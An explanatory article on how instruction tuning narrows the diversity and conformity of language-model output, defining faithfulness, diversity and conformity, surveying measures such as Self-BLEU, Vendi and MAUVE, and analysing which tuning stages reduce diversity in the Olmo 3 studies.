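# How instruction tuning reduces the diversity and conformity of generated text, and what this does to synthetic data

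## What do faithfulness, diversity and conformity mean in generated text?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to do what a prompt asks. A model that has only learned from a large body of text will continue whatever text it receives. After instruction tuning, it will answer a question, summarise a document or write a film review on request. But tuning also makes the model's answers more alike. If it is given the same open question fifty times, its answers will usually resemble one another more than an untuned model's would. A large collection of its texts can also match real human writing poorly, even when each text does exactly what its prompt asked. Someone who reads a single answer will hardly notice either problem, but both matter more to people who use thousands of such texts to train or test other models.

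Faithfulness is the quality of a single text, diversity is the variety within a set of texts, and conformity is how closely that set resembles real writing. A generator can do well on any one of these while failing on the others.

### How a model writes, and what tuning changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the text is complete. Because each draw is random, one prompt can lead to many texts, each with its own probability. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses Q for this distribution over whole texts and P for the distribution of human text. Q depends on both the model and how the tokens are drawn.

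The best-known control on how tokens are drawn is temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature therefore gives less likely tokens a better chance of being chosen. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 2 model write film reviews at several temperatures and estimated the effective number of distinct reviews in each set. The estimate rose from about 482 at temperature 0.2 to about 2,082 at temperature 1.2.

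Another control, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. This removes a lot of nonsense, but it also prevents the model from producing some ordinary human sentences. Pillutla and colleagues tested a small version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, and found that nucleus sampling gave slightly less degenerate text than sampling from the full distribution but covered less of what humans write.

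A base model is a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which training raises the probability of whichever token actually came next in a large corpus. Its distribution leans towards that of the corpus, dull and badly spelled parts included. Instruction tuning then changes the model in up to three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to example pairs of a prompt and a wanted response.
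- Preference tuning works from judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those judgements and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model from the pairs themselves, without a reward model.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

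Pretraining and SFT both train a model to imitate a body of text, though the one used in SFT is far smaller and more selective. Preference tuning and RLVR train a model to produce text that scores well, which it can do without reproducing the variety of any body of text.

### What people use the texts for

Synthetic data is text written by a model that people use as data. *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation among the uses of synthetic data. People usually use it because human data costs too much, hardly exists for the task or raises privacy concerns. In June 2024, Long, Wang and colleagues counted more than 300 datasets tagged as synthetic on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

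The generator is the model that writes such a dataset, and the student is the model that learns from it. Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews by sentiment but has few labelled ones. It can prompt a generator for ten thousand labelled reviews and train a small classifier on them. If the generator writes only enthusiastic reviews in polished prose, the student isn't trained on lukewarm reviews full of typos, which may be most of what it later has to sort.

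### Three properties and their rival names

Faithfulness is a property of a single output. An output is faithful if it does what its prompt, label or source document requires. A faithful film review, for example, discusses the film, expresses the sentiment given by its label, and makes up no scenes. To judge faithfulness, one needs only the output and the prompt, label or document it should follow. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects several ways of scoring it. For instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, one score is the share of prompts whose output satisfies every such instruction. For a text that draws on documents, one score is the share of its sentences that the documents fully support.

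Diversity is the extent to which the texts in a set differ from one another, so a single review has none. Conformity is also a property of a set, but it measures how closely the generated texts match the real texts they stand for. It therefore depends on which real texts are used for comparison, since reviews that match those in a national newspaper will not match those on a fan forum.

If a set of generated texts matches the real texts perfectly, it must be exactly as diverse as they are. But a set can be as diverse as the real one, or much more so, and still conform poorly because it varies in the wrong ways.

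More diversity is not always better. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variation depends on the task's purpose. If a model gave fifty different answers to a question about the capital of France, at least forty-nine would be wrong, but near-identical answers to a request for story ideas would be of little use. Some tasks need both variety and consistency. For example, programs that solve the same problem may differ in their code but must return the same result. Conformity avoids part of this difficulty because the real texts determine how much variation is right, but somebody has to choose those texts.

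The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "faithful". Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, call synthetic data unfaithful when its distribution differs from that of real-world data, which is a failure of conformity. They had ChatGPT write sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts of the kind people post on Twitter, and trained a classifier to tell real texts from generated ones. The classifier labelled 95% of the real texts as real, but only 4% of the texts generated from a simple prompt. Three of the researchers also read hundreds of examples and found few topics, few kinds of sarcasm and frequent openings with "Oh" or "Wow". Many of these texts presumably were sarcastic, as the prompt required. If so, they were individually faithful to the prompt, even though the set as a whole did not conform to the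 real data.

Long and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the correctness of single items, which wrong labels and irrelevant content reduce. Zhang and colleagues use the broader term "fidelity" for agreement with either the intended content or the target distribution, so some of the measures they list score single outputs and others compare whole collections.

| Property | Belongs to | Other names for it |
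|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | One output | Instructional fidelity (Zhang and colleagues); correctness |
| Diversity | A set of outputs | Heterogeneity (Dhingra) |
| Conformity | A set of outputs, compared with real texts | Faithfulness (Veselovsky and colleagues); fidelity (Zhang and colleagues, in part); distributional alignment |

A model whose reviews all sound alike has low conformity, because real reviews vary, though it might be called conformist in everyday English. Clustering on a few typical answers is called homogeneity. Its extreme form, in which one or a few answers take nearly all the probability, is called mode collapse.

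### Three generators of film reviews

In this made-up example, 60% of real film reviews are mixed, 25% are positive and 15% are negative. Three generators receive the prompt "Write a film review". Generator A writes only positive reviews. Generator B writes equal numbers of each kind. Generator C's reviews match the real proportions, but one in ten of its texts is not a film review.

A simple measure of conformity in a case like this is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and generated shares:

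$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The total variation distance is 0 when two distributions match exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common. For generator A, the absolute differences in shares sum to 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 1.50, and half of that is 0.75. One can measure diversity with the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. This "effective number" is 3 when three kinds are equally common and 1 when only one kind occurs.

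| | Mixed | Positive | Negative | Off topic | Faithful texts | Total variation distance | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0% | – | 0 | 2.6 |
| Generator A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Generator B | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| Generator C | 54% | 22.5% | 13.5% | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 3.2 |

Every review from generator A is a film review, as the prompt required, so checking the reviews one at a time reveals no fault. As a set, however, they have no diversity of sentiment and are far from the real distribution. Generator B is just as faithful and is more diverse than the real reviews, with an effective number of 3.0 against 2.6. It still differs from the real distribution by 0.27 because it produces too few mixed reviews and too many negative ones. Generator C comes closest to the real distribution,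 but it is the only one of the three that produces faulty texts.

Generator C has the highest diversity score in the last column, but only because its off-topic texts count as a fourth kind of review. Irrelevant text will raise any diversity measure based only on differences within the set.

Real datasets can have much the same faults as generators A and B, and sometimes the prompt causes them. Zhu and colleagues' prompt asked for positive or negative reviews in five genres and told the model to be creative and write unique reviews. That design was sensible for a study of diversity, but allowing only those two labels excludes mixed reviews, whichever model is used.

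### Measures of diversity

The oldest measures count shared strings of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. In self-BLEU the other generated texts serve as the references:

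$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \{x_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A high Self-BLEU score means that the texts repeat each other's phrases. Self-BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so two reviews that make the same point in different words count as different. It also doesn't distinguish variety from noise. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that produced random words would get a perfect score for diversity.

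Embeddings are the usual remedy. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together. Let u with the index a stand for the embedding of text a, scaled to length one. The product of two such embeddings is their cosine similarity, and the mean pairwise cosine similarity S averages it over all pairs among n texts:

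$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b} u_a \cdot u_b$$

The mean pairwise cosine distance is 1 − S. This has become a standard way to compare tuned models. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) uses it on two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, after each stage of tuning. It draws 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended queries and averages the similarity among the responses to each query. It excludes base models from this comparison because they need special prompts to give coherent answers, and those prompts would confound the result.

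S is less reliable than it looks, partly because it depends on text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the topics and authors stayed the same at every length. With the embedding model DeBERTa, mean similarity still rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, an embedding model trained specifically to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Only with a third model, mpnet, did it stay nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151. The scores also differ so much between models that a similarity of, say, 0.6 has no fixed meaning across them.

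An error of this size can produce a false finding. An earlier analysis of the same Reddit data had suggested that conservative discussion became more uniform after late 2022, while liberal discussion changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment in their sample with a random one of similar length, 81% of that difference remained. They recommend comparing only texts of similar length. Likewise, if a tuned model writes longer answers than its base model, some of its apparent homogeneity may be due to length.

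A similarity score also needs a baseline. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported that many language models converge on similar answers to open-ended questions, which they called the "Artificial Hivemind". Their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which has a median of about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that even when two answers to the same prompt express different ideas, their median similarity is 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, the level that the 2025 paper took as a sign of convergence. The original same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is smaller with this baseline but still present.

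Schaeffer and colleagues found that a matching set of human answers was missing. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) supplies one for 23 models and 13 languages. It found that model answers were closer together than human answers in every language except Basque, where human answers were closer. Two answers from the same model had a mean similarity of 0.857, against 0.750 for answers from two different models. Most pairs of different models still resembled each other more than two human respondents did. Comparing models with humans is more informative than using a fixed similarity threshold, because human answers to the same prompt also share its topic and vocabulary.

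A single cosine similarity score doesn't show in what way texts are alike. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) distinguishes lexical variety (word choice), syntactic variety (sentence structure) and semantic variety (content), and applies its semantic measure to extracted keywords instead of full texts. Texts can vary in one of these ways without varying in another. Dhingra cites Xu and colleagues, who found that models can write stories that differ in wording but repeat plot elements. Self-BLEU would rate such stories as diverse. An embedding that responds mainly to content would rate them as alike, and would give much the same score to stories that also repeated each other's sentences. If two models produce similar content in different forms, embedding similarity alone will therefore not show the difference in form.

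Reporting both kinds of measure can give a stronger result than either alone. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) used both to compare human-written texts with mathematics problems and essay feedback written by six models. For the mathematics problems, self-BLEU was 73% to 136% higher than for the human texts, and embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher. For the essay feedback, self-BLEU was 45% to 98% higher and embedding similarity was 27% to 50% higher. The gap persisted after the researchers masked superficial variation. The models' texts were less varied in both wording and content.

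The Vendi score turns pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct texts. One builds an n-by-n table K of the similarities between all texts, divides it by n and computes the eigenvalues λ of the result, which indicate how the texts divide among independent directions. The score, as Zhu and colleagues give it, is

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score equals 1 when all the texts are identical and n when no two have anything in common. If reviews of the same kind have similarity 1 and reviews of different kinds have similarity 0, the Vendi scores of the three film-review generators equal the effective numbers in the table above. The score is easier to interpret than an average cosine, but it depends on the same embeddings and shares the weakness seen with generator C, where off-topic text raises the score. It can also be slow for large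 sets, because the time needed to compute eigenvalues grows with the cube of n under most similarity functions.

One can obtain an effective number without embeddings by labelling the ideas directly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all responses, but 132 responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Counting every comparison, rather than only answers with a single metaphor, therefore more than tripled the result.

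### Measures of conformity

These diversity measures don't compare generated texts with real ones, so they can't show how much diversity would be right. The simplest measure that does make this comparison, described by Zhang and colleagues, is the cosine similarity between the average embedding of the synthetic texts and the average embedding of the real texts. Because it compares only the averages, a generator that wrote the same average review ten thousand times could score close to 1, the maximum.

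MAUVE compares the whole distributions. Pillutla and colleagues start from two kinds of error. A Type I error occurs when the model gives high probability to text that humans would hardly ever write, such as a sentence that repeats itself endlessly. A Type II error occurs when the model cannot produce text that humans do write. The natural measure for both is the KL divergence, which gauges how far one probability distribution lies from another:

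$$KL(Q\,|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

KL(Q|P) captures Type I errors, and KL(P|Q) captures Type II errors. Either can be infinite, and an infinite score doesn't help us decide which generator is worse. In the film review example, KL(P|Q) is infinite for generator A because A never writes a mixed review, which leads to a division by zero. KL(Q|P) is infinite for generator C because C sometimes writes off-topic text, which has probability zero among real reviews.

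The way out is to compare each distribution with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The blend gives some probability to everything that either distribution contains, and both divergences stay finite. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the two errors trace a curve:

$$C(P,Q) = \big\{\big(e^{-c\,KL(Q|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,KL(P|R_\lambda)}\big) : 0 < \lambda < 1\big\}$$

MAUVE is the area under this curve, where c is a scaling constant. It reaches 1 only when Q equals P. Since nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, the calculation uses samples. It embeds thousands of human and generated texts, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and compares how the two sets spread over the clusters. In tests by Pillutla and colleagues, MAUVE scores agreed with human judgements of text better than earlier measures did.

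MAUVE combines both kinds of error into one number, so its score doesn't show which kind a generator makes. Le Bronnec and colleagues demonstrated this with a reference set of world news and sport articles. They compared it with a set containing only world news, which covers too little, and with an even mix of world news, sport, business and technology, which covers too much. MAUVE gave the two sets almost identical scores. The film reviews give a similar result. Averaging the two divergences at the even blend (λ = ½) gives 0.040 for generator B and 0.036 for generator C, even though one has the wrong mix of opinions and the other writes irrelevant text.

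Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore borrowed a pair of measures from research on image generation. The support of a distribution is the region of texts that it can produce at all. Their definitions are

$$\text{Precision} = Q(\text{Supp}(P)), \qquad \text{Recall} = P(\text{Supp}(Q))$$

Precision is the share of generated texts that fall in the region of real texts, and the study treats it as a measure of quality. Recall is the share of real texts that fall in the region the generator can reach, so a generator with low recall leaves out things people write. Generator A has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.25 because it reaches only the positive quarter of real reviews. Generator C has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.

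With real text, the two regions are unknown, so the study estimates them from samples. It embeds 4,000 real and 4,000 generated texts with GPT-2 Large and reduces the number of dimensions. It then draws a ball around each text, just large enough to reach the fourth-nearest text in the same set. Together, the balls around real texts form the estimated region of real text. Precision is the fraction of generated texts inside that region. Recall is the fraction of real texts inside the balls around generated texts.

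The researchers applied this to several models, including base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In the main test, each model continued web pages from their first ten words. Compared with the corresponding base models, the tuned models had higher precision, meaning more of their text looked like real web text, and lower recall, meaning their text covered less of the range of real web text. Larger models had higher recall. In a second task, writing Wikipedia-style biographies, the tuned models regained much of their recall as the researchers added more example biographies to the prompt, until the gain levelled off.

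Researchers can also use precision and recall to compare two models when no human reference exists. On 50 creative writing instructions, Le Bronnec and colleagues used the output of Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference. The smaller Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83, which means that nearly everything it wrote fell within the larger model's range but did not cover all of it.

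This is good evidence that tuning can raise the quality of single texts while making the set less varied, though the test was close to the base models' training, which favours them. The models date from 2023 or earlier. The estimates are sensitive to outliers and become stable only from about 3,000 samples. The researchers checked their measures against ratings by GPT-3.5, which is a weak substitute for human readers. Other approaches measure how far one set of embeddings must move to match the other, or count how often a judge fails to tell generated texts from real ones.

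Precision and recall also have a limitation: by definition, they measure only whether a kind of text occurs, not how often. Generator B produces the three kinds of text in equal shares, while the real shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, yet it scores a perfect 1 on both.

When researchers can label the kinds of text, they can compare how often each kind occurs in human and generated text. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* does this for feedback on essays, where one comment may use several strategies. Commands occurred in 47% of the human comments and 73% of the models' comments, and corrections in 25% and 56%. Questions to the student were uncommon in the human teachers' comments and even rarer in the models'. Because the models still asked some questions, these differences would not show up in a measure of whether each strategy occurs at all.

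## At which stage of tuning is diversity lost?

Many readers first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the loss of diversity because of a model that had not been trained with it. In 2022 an online writer known as janus described this OpenAI model, which had only gone through supervised fine-tuning and kept completing one prompt with the number 97. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that a later OpenAI model that did use RLHF no longer kept answering 97 to the same prompt. On another prompt, the base model's answers were less varied than those of either tuned model. These few prompts could not settle which stage reduces diversity.

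Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a far more careful test. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on roughly 120,000 posts with summaries, and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reward model had learned from about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. During reinforcement learning, the total reward for a summary y of a post x was

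$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, KL\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big)$$

Here RM is the reward model's score, and the KL term penalises the model for drifting from the SFT model it started as. The constant β, set to 0.05, controls the penalty's strength.

The researchers then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They measured diversity with the mean pairwise cosine distance and with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), a version of Distinct-n that corrects for text length. They also used a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. A set scores as more diverse on the NLI measure if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. The RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much less varied than the SFT model's on EAD and cosine distance, but there was no meaningful difference on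 the NLI measure.

When one summary was taken from each of the 500 posts, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, so RLHF had also made summaries of unrelated posts slightly more alike. The reward model alone can't explain this. When Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries on EAD and cosine distance. Strengthening the KL penalty should have preserved the SFT model's variety, but it reduced both quality and diversity per post. The RLHF model did write better summaries, as judged by GPT-4, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, a kind of text it had not been trained on.

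This is good evidence that RLHF can make a model's output less diverse than it was after SFT, at least in summarisation. In an initial test on general instruction following, the same researchers saw no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspected that their measures suited short texts better than long ones. They compared RLHF with SFT, not with the base model, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

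O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, examined each step of a controlled tuning pipeline. They measured the diversity of a model's next-token predictions separately from the diversity of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite that paper as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, and cite others as attributing the loss to SFT or DPO. They object that nobody had asked how much of the loss depends on the training data and how much on the method.

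### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions (checkpoints) as well as the finished models. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 tuned models from three lineages.

- The Think lineage (three checkpoints) learns to write out its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain-of-thought. Its SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and a stage of RLVR follow.
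- The Instruct lineage (three checkpoints) answers directly. Its SFT stage uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, with the reasoning removed. It then goes through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and RLVR.
- The RL-Zero lineage (six checkpoints) skips SFT and DPO. Each checkpoint comes from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

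The 15 tasks cover summarisation, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks have 500 prompts, and the researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. They deleted any reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure, which they call semantic diversity, was the mean pairwise cosine distance among the 16 answers.

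The table shows the gain or loss in semantic diversity at each stage for seven of the tasks and for the average of all 15. Each figure is a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity on that task.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: kept | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Instruct: kept | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | −53 | −2 | +1 | 46 | −24 | −19 | +1 | 59 | 93 |
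| XSum (summaries of news) | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 | 94 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | −73 | −7 | +9 | 28 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23 | 105 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | −60 | −8 | +6 | 38 | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26 | 103 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 | 95 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 | 100 |
| PRISM (contested values) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 | 95 |
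| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happens at SFT, while Instruct loses 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. The two lineages end with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's.

The 38% figure for Instruct needs careful reading because the Instruct SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT made the answers more varied, recovering a median of 40% of the diversity the first round had removed. The recovery varied widely by task. It was almost 90% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but on two tasks diversity fell further. Still, this is perhaps the clearest sign in the study that SFT has no fixed effect on diversity, since the same training method lowered it with one dataset and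 raised it with another.

DPO also reduced diversity by different amounts in the two lineages. By Karouzos and colleagues' averages, it removed roughly a tenth of the diversity that SFT had left in Think, but more than a third in Instruct. They attribute the difference mainly to the state of the model when DPO began, because DPO has little to push apart or suppress if the model's answers are already alike. That may be right, but the two lineages also trained on different preference pairs, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

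In the final stage, reinforcement learning slightly raised Think's diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. It usually lowered Instruct's diversity a little. The one large drop was on GSM8K, where Instruct had regained diversity during DPO and then lost an amount equal to 37% of the base level. Reinforcement learning on that task rewards only the correct final number.

### What RL-Zero kept, and what it learned

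RL-Zero's 93% may reflect how little training changed most of these models, rather than show that reinforcement learning does no harm without SFT and DPO. Training that hardly changes what a model can do also tends to preserve its diversity. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time.

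One RL-Zero model did learn a lot after longer training on code, raising its success rate on HumanEval from the base model's 1.6% to 66.5%. The cosine distance among all its answers stayed high, at 0.439 compared with 0.411 for the base model. Among its correct answers, however, the distance was only 0.071, lower than the finished Instruct model's 0.091. Because this is one model on one task, it is only weak evidence against treating the 93% as a property of reinforcement learning in general.

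The kind of reward also seems to matter. Karouzos and colleagues report that the model trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one of the models trained with rewards for code kept 88%. They conclude that rewards for passing tests narrow answers more than rewards for obeying a format. The instruction-following model's diversity still changed a lot on individual datasets. It more than doubled on CRUXEval, from 0.239 to 0.491, and fell by almost half on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, from 0.319 to 0.176.

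### More words, fewer meanings

The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct texts in a set. Averaged over all tasks, it was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 answers from the finished Think or Instruct model. On GSM8K, Think scored only 1.3. For stories, the task on which the base model was most varied, the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lineages. The judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons, so individual stories improved a great deal even though the set became more uniform. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the cosine distance, so its agreement with that measure is not independent confirmation.

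The lexical measure, EAD, often moved in the opposite direction. In both finished lineages it was higher than in the base model on ten tasks and lower on five: XSum, GSM8K, algebra problems and the two coding tasks. The largest rise was in stories, where Think's score went from 0.23 to 0.80 as semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues read this as varied wording for the same content. Some of the rise could instead come from tuning having stopped the model from repeating itself within a story. EAD pools the word sequences from all 16 answers, so a base model that does this will get a low score even if its stories are nothing like one another.

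The NLI measure shows a smaller loss than cosine distance does. A score above 1 means the answers contradict each other more often than they imply each other. For stories, the score was 1.16 in the base model, 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think stayed above 1 and Instruct fell to 0.95. Contradictory answers might reflect different views or just incoherence, and the researchers could not tell which.

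Differences in text length might account for some of the loss in cosine distance. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average length of answers on a task does not predict how diverse they are, but length could still matter when models write at different lengths on the same task. Their choice of embedding model is more reassuring, because they used a version of mpnet, which was barely sensitive to length in Liu and Shu's tests. However, those tests stopped at 150 words, and the stories here average about 700.

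### Switching off the reasoning

Think and Instruct differ in format as well as training data, because Think reasons before it answers. The reasoning itself may make all 16 attempts similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each response with an empty, already closed reasoning block. If the format caused the loss of diversity, this should have restored it.

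Having the model answer without reasoning did not restore diversity on 12 of the 15 tasks. On GSM8K, the cosine distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, compared with 0.172 in the base model. Stories showed a small gain, from 0.199 to 0.245, but this was still less than half the base model's 0.540. Accuracy also fell, by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. For these tasks, it is sound to conclude that the narrowing lies in what the model learned and that users can't undo it by asking for direct answers.

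The paper's text extends this conclusion to every task, but its figures for summarisation do not fit.

| Summarisation task | Base model | Think with reasoning | Think without reasoning | Wins against reference, with reasoning | Wins against reference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

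Without reasoning, Think regained 84% of its lost diversity on TL;DR, 69% on CNN/DailyMail and 21% on XSum. But quality fell steeply, as measured by how often a judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary (last two columns). On TL;DR, the model without reasoning did worse than the base model, which won 26% of the time. The extra variety could therefore consist largely of bad summaries. A model trained to reason has also had little training in answering without it, so its behaviour in this condition is hard to interpret. Even so, the format evidently affects diversity in summarisation.

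### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

If a base model gets a problem wrong in eight different ways and a tuned model gets it right every time, diversity has fallen, but the loss is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues therefore tried to separate the removal of errors from a narrowing among correct answers, using tasks where a program can check the result. For each prompt, they computed the mean cosine distance among all 16 answers, D<sub>a</sub>, and among the correct answers only, D<sub>c</sub>. Prompts with fewer than two correct answers have no D<sub>c</sub>.

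If tuning only removed errors, D<sub>a</sub> would fall and D<sub>c</sub> would stay where it was. The share of the loss that amounts to real narrowing is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

For the finished Instruct model on GSM8K, D<sub>a</sub> fell by 0.094 and D<sub>c</sub> by 0.061, so the share is 65%. The next table shows the shares calculated this way from the study's values for Instruct, beside the percentages in the paper's text.

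| Task | D<sub>a</sub>, base to Instruct | D<sub>c</sub>, base to Instruct | Narrowing among correct answers | Share given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
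| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the rows roughly match the text, but for MBPP the text gives narrowing a share of 38%, while the values imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The Instruct values leave exactly 38% for removed errors, so the text may have swapped the two shares. Another measurement in the study supports the higher figure. It compares the structure of correct programs, ignoring details such as layout, on a scale where 0 means identical. On MBPP the average difference fell from 0.927 in the base model to 0.693 in Instruct and 0.590 in Think. On HumanEval it hardly changed in Instruct (0.590 to 0.593) and fell only to 0.531 in Think.

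How much of the lost variety came from incorrect answers and how much from acceptable ones depends heavily on the task. Nearly all of it came from incorrect answers on HumanEval, but from acceptable answers when the task was to follow checkable instructions.

These shares are rough because the two models' D<sub>c</sub> values come from different sets of problems. A base model that often fails will have two correct answers mainly on the easier prompts. The HumanEval share is the least reliable, since the study's tables list the base model's accuracy there as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

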